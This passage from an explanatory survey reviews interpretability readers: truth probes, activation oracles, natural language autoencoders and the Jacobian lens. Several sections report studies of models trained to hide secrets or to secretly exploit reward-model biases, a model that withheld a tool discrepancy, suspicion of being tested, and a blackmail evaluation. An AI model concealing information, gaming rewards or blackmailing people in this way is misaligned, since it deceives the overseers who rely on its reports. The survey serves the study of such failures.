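Yan and colleagues also resample the images to produce a set of possible labels for each unit that includes the right one with a guaranteed probability. All these guarantees assume that future images come from the same source as the sample. To show the danger of a wrong label, the researchers describe a chest X-ray network in which a unit labeled as detecting cloudy lung tissue really responds to a hospital's markings. If the tissue and the markings nearly always occurred together in the sample, both labels would match the unit well, and the guarantee would not help us choose the right one. The same would be true of "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" if the sample contained few fakes.

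### Estimating where proof costs too much

Gross and colleagues suggest the Alignment Research Center's heuristic arguments as a possible way around structureless error. These arguments estimate a quantity instead of proving a bound on it, and they treat parts of a calculation as independent unless there is a known connection between them. For the 100 terms of 0.1 or −0.1, the estimated total would be about 1 in either direction, instead of the worst case of 10. The estimate could be wrong, and it would change if a connection between the terms were discovered.

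In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Center published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which tests the approach on networks with random weights. They estimate a network's average output when its inputs follow bell curves. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the outputs. Their method calculates the estimate from the weights without running the network.

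A single ReLU unit shows how this is possible. Suppose it multiplies two independent inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results, and each input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum then follows a bell curve with standard deviation 5, so the unit's average output is exactly

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 1.99.$$

Averaging 10,000 random samples would typically leave an error of about 0.03. In later layers, the units' values are related to one another and no longer follow exact bell curves. The method therefore passes each unit's average, and a measure of how pairs of units vary together, from layer to layer. More detailed versions also pass along corrections for departures from a bell curve.

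In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, for the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that, at any fixed depth, their method's advantage grows with the number of units per layer. The proof covers only units that compute polynomials and applies only when the required error is small enough.

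The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. If an output exceeds some threshold on two inputs in a million, a random sample of 5,695 inputs will almost always contain none of them, so the estimate from sampling will be zero. With about the same computation, the method estimated probabilities of this size with a typical error below 30%. A translator's most dangerous mistakes might be just as rare, so random testing could easily miss them.

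These results are for random networks, and the theorem concerns the average error over many of them, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular one. Training also creates connections between weights, which the method would wrongly assume don't exist. The researchers used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than the ordinary method, possibly because of those connections. They expect estimates for trained networks to need information about how training produced the weights.

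They conjecture that, given such information, reasoning from a network's mechanism can match any other way of estimating its behaviour. If so, someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. Nobody has proved the conjecture. The current method also needs an exact formula for the distribution of inputs. Developers may have one for a board game or a simulated vault, but not for footage from a real vault.

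## What trained readers of internal states recover

Nobody has a formula for the texts that people send to language models either. To find out what such a model represents, researchers often train a second program to read its internal activity and describe the contents in words. These readers are the closest thing to a working translator. They lack the kind of proof that researchers have for tiny networks, so only experiments can show whether a reader's description is based on the model's internal state or is a guess.

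### Looking for truth with a probe

Probes, which read one fact from a network's activity, are the oldest of these readers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how studies between 2016 and 2019 used them to find many kinds of information in networks, such as grammatical categories and sentence length. It adds that a network might never use the information a probe finds, so researchers still have to consider carefully what such a finding shows.

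A probe trained on labelled examples can learn the labellers' mistakes. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a probe for truth that needed no labels. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". The probe turns the network's activity on the two versions into two numbers between 0 and 1, *p*₁ and *p*₂. If these are the probabilities that each version is true, they should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. Training therefore minimises

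$$(p_1+p_2-1)^2+\min(p_1,p_2)^2.$$

Values of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while two values of 0.5 give 0.25.

A probe can also get a low penalty by tracking a property other than truth. "A human judge would accept this answer" also holds for one version and fails for the other, so a probe that works as a human simulator can score just as well. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added a character's opinion to the prompts and showed that the probe could pick up the opinion instead of the truth.

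In the same year Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models, training them further to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear probes on labelled questions that mentioned Alice, which the models answered correctly, and applied the probes to questions that mentioned Bob. The probes usually recovered the right answer when the model gave the wrong one, especially in the middle layers.

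So a network can represent a correct answer that it doesn't output, in a form simple enough for a linear map to find. But in these tests the truth was always what the model would have said for Alice, so a probe for the truth and a probe for the model's answer for Alice would have scored the same.

### Asking questions about a state

A probe detects only the property it was built to detect. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer any question about another model's internal activity.

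They run the target model on a text and record its activity at one layer. Each token gives a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The oracle is a copy of the target model, and its prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder for each recorded vector, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each recorded vector *v* to the oracle's own activity *h* at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same length:

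$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The oracle then writes its answer in the usual way.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples. In some, it had to answer questions about instructions the target model was following, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about the text, including whether a statement was true. In the rest, it had to reproduce up to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded ones. This last task needs no human labels, so any text can supply more examples.

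Researchers tested the oracle on models with planted secrets. Twenty of these models hinted at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. Others had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it, or followed coded instructions that they wouldn't reveal. The oracle's training had included no activity from fine-tuned models. It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internals, and identified the coded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

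On one of the three kinds of secret, a method that used only the model's outputs did better than the oracle, which reads the model's internal states. The strongest such method began the user's message with words like "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

In a fourth test, the oracle received the difference between a model's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. An investigating program used the oracle's descriptions to guess what had changed. It usually identified the subject of the bad advice, as it did when using an earlier method that needed about 100 trial runs to tune. Both methods averaged 2 out of 5. Higher scores may not have been possible, since most of the fine-tuned models misbehaved only on their one subject.

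### Reading or guessing

An oracle can give the right answer without reading anything beyond the input. It might recover the text from the activity and then reason about it, as any reader of the transcript could. For the SmartVault, that would mean recovering the predicted footage and reporting what a viewer would conclude, which is what the human simulator does. The training examples don't prevent this, because a program that worked this way could do well on them. Such a program and one that reads more than the text can both fit the same answers, a difficulty like the one Friedl and colleagues proved for feedback on behaviour.

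Li and colleagues objected in 2025 that a reader might succeed just by recovering the input text, and they designed a test for this. They fine-tuned a model on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods and sports, then gave it only a person's name. The input didn't contain the answer, so recovering the text couldn't help a reader. Earlier readers did hardly better than chance.

Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the test with 100 invented people. The oracle was a copy of the original model, which had never learned facts about these people, so it couldn't answer from its own knowledge. With openly available models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained oracle to about 14% for the fully trained one. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. Some of the rise might come from better-phrased guesses, but the trained oracles also clearly beat untrained ones when choosing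 between only two answers.

These scores are low, although the fine-tuned models produced the facts more than 80% of the time when asked openly. The facts may be stored in a model's weights without appearing in its activity when it processes a name. In a related dataset, linear probes reached only 25%.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a formal reason for using planted facts. Under its definitions, a monitor that reads internal states can outperform one that reads the transcript, but only when the state supports an account that the input doesn't. When a reader correctly reports something evident from the transcript, we can't tell whether it used the internal state or the transcript.

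Another test is to replace the internal state and keep the question the same. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) includes this check for its own reader. If the answer stays the same after the swap, the reader was guessing from the question. If the answer changes, the reader may still have recovered a different text from the new state and reasoned from that text. Detecting this requires testing the reader on facts that the text doesn't contain.

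Oracles sometimes guess from the question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained some oracles with a simpler recipe and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle to explain a model's answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, its explanation was an invented story about memorable brand names. Karvonen and colleagues also report frequent wrong guesses, because they did not train their oracle to express doubt.

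### Rebuilding a state from its description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main method, the natural language autoencoder, does not use a question. It consists of two programs that both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives one vector of activity and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor uses only that description to estimate the vector. The researchers train the two together and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, so they don't need to know beforehand what the vector represents.

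They measure success by

$$1-\frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean vector}}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstructor that ignores the description and always outputs the mean scores 0. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so they lost between a fifth and two fifths of the variation. Because the score uses squared errors, even a score of 0.8 leaves a typical error about 45% as large as that from guessing the mean.

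A high score doesn't prove that the words are right, because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the score compares vectors, not claims. Suppose the verbaliser writes "camera" whenever the state represents a diamond, and the reconstructor learns to decode "camera" as a diamond. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false, as in Putnam's shifted readings.

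Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a cruder version of this problem in early experiments, when some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction score kept rising. To prevent this, they now first train both programs on ordinary English summaries, written by another Claude model, of what a language model might be attending to at a given point in a text. They also tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the verbalisers' descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so little of the information was in the exact wording or order. A consistent swap of "camera" for "diamond" would still pass these tests, because a paraphrase would preserve it. Training on the English summaries makes such a swap unlikely, but the reward does not penalise it.

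The verbaliser sometimes stated false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Its claims about a text's general theme were right more often than its claims about names or quotations, and its false claims were usually related to the text. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant through training, even as the reconstructions improved.

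If the reconstructor can identify false claims, deleting a false claim should harm the reconstruction less than deleting a true one. This was true on average but unreliable for individual descriptions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures how much worse the reconstruction gets when a claim is reversed, and describes a case in which the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false claim.

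Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right vector from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same vectors better. Both results are possible because ten yes-or-no facts are enough to pick one item from 1,000, so a long description can identify its vector even if most of its claims are wrong.

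*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more direct test. Researchers started some autoencoders with plausible descriptions and others with implausible ones, such as a claim that a baking recipe is about dogs. They don't call these descriptions false because they can't rule out that the model is computing something about dogs. Training for reconstruction raised the share of plausible descriptions from 0.08% to only 0.7% in the group that began with implausible ones, and lowered it from 21% to 7.6% in the other group. If this also happens in larger models, the descriptions' plausibility comes mainly from the initial summaries. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their descriptions in cases where they knew what the activity should contain, and found that the descriptions became more informative during training. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86%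 in one classification score.

The obvious repair is to reward true claims. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a language model to rate each description from 1 to 9 by checking it against the source text and against continuations that the target model wrote. This should reduce invented quotations. But a verbaliser could get a high rating by inferring facts about the text and the model's behaviour, without correctly describing the model's internal state, as a translator must.

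### The words a model is ready to say

A simpler reader is less able to make up an answer that isn't in the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* showed that a powerful map can do a task itself instead of finding the answer in the network, and an oracle or verbaliser is a whole language model. The reader in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is a single linear map for each layer, and it is not trained to give correct answers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026), a short account of the same study, illustrates its subject with the difference between an image that comes to mind and the brain activity that adjusts our posture.

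The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures what a layer's activity tends to make the model say later. Let *h*ₗ,ₜ be the activity in layer *l* at token *t*, and let *h*_final,ₛ be the activity in the last layer at the same token or a later one, *s*. The researchers calculate how much each number in the last layer changes when they slightly change each number in layer *l*, then average over positions in 1,000 texts:

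$$J_l=\text{average of }\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},s}}{\partial h_{l,t}}.$$

Multiplying a state by *J*ₗ, and then by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading. Averaging over many texts identifies what the model is ready to output in general, rather than what it outputs in one place.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

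About 25 of the lens's directions are typically active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity. To see what the rest of the activity does, the researchers found the model's representation of a concept without using the lens and split it into a part made from the lens's directions and a remainder. They then swapped one concept for another using each part separately.

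| What they exchanged | Naming an item the model had thought of: new item among the five likeliest outputs | Questions with an intermediate step: new answer became the likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's directions for the two words | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept made from the lens's directions | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

In the naming task, the remainder accounted for about 93% of the concept's variation but had little effect. When the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the lens's directions in later layers, the remainder's success rate on the questions fell from 28% to 6%.

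The part of the model's internal state outside the lens's directions still drives much of its behavior. In one experiment, the model was given a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the lens's directions. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

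Some information doesn't show up in the lens until someone asks the model about it. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long the lines were, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at twenty positions in the text. A reader that relied on the lens would have missed the line length while the model was using it. If a predictor tracked a theft in the same way, the lens might not show the theft unless the operators asked about it.

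The share of variation an autoencoder recovers is also a poor measure of how much it recovers of what matters to the model. An autoencoder that scores 0.8 misses a fifth of the variation, which could in principle include the entire tenth that the model uses to report and reason.

The lens also can't read roughly the first third of the layers, and it covers only concepts that fit in a single token. It gives a list of words instead of a statement, so if "diamond" and "stolen" both scored highly, we wouldn't know whether the model represented the diamond as stolen or had considered and rejected the idea.

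### Following up what a reader reports

Even an unreliable reader can help researchers decide where to look for the cause of a model's behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions of its internal states mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before anything in the message pointed to it. The researchers suspected that the training data contained messages translated into English with the replies left in the original language, and they found examples when they searched the data.

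In another case, a rigged tool gave the model 492 as the answer to a sum, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested the model had worked out the sum beforehand and relied on its own answer. A separate method, which estimates how features inside the model affect its output, supported this explanation.

Researchers can also edit a description and test the effect. Claude Opus 4.6 had planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt the activity from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's state. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This result might only show that adding "mouse" to a state makes the word more likely. In a better test, a hidden instruction rewarded even numbers while the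 user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit added no instruction to choose odd numbers. But the effect is fragile, because the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up and didn't recur in the publicly available version.

When researchers can't observe the truth directly, they can check whether the reports change as expected. To find out whether a model suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any description mentioned a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions were counted, and both were about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 real tests, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. More realistic prompts lowered the rate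 or left it unchanged. The researchers consider these rates useful for comparisons, but not measurements of how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

They also ran a full investigation of a model with a planted aim. Its training included an invented research paper on the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and it had learned to exploit those biases secretly. An investigating program with access to the autoencoder could discover this aim without seeing the training data. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model, so when it named the invented study, it might have been recalling the paper instead of reading the state. The output of an autoencoder built for a later layer didn't mention reward models, which suggests that the verbaliser's output also depended on the state. The Jacobian lens, which has no knowledge of its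 own to recall, also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model with this planted aim, even on prompts like "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a model without it.

For everyday use, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than details. They also give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, because these were more often true. They could establish this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check, and it is unknown whether it also holds for claims about what the model is thinking. Reading more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript this way is impractical, because each token's description is itself hundreds of tokens long.

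A missing report is weaker evidence than a positive one. In one evaluation, the model had the chance to blackmail an engineer, and it sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. The autoencoder detected this suspicion less often than the model stated it. A sample of fifty random tokens could easily miss the relevant passage, but descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it either. If a reader of the SmartVault's predictor never mentions a theft, the operators can't conclude that the predictor doesn't represent one.
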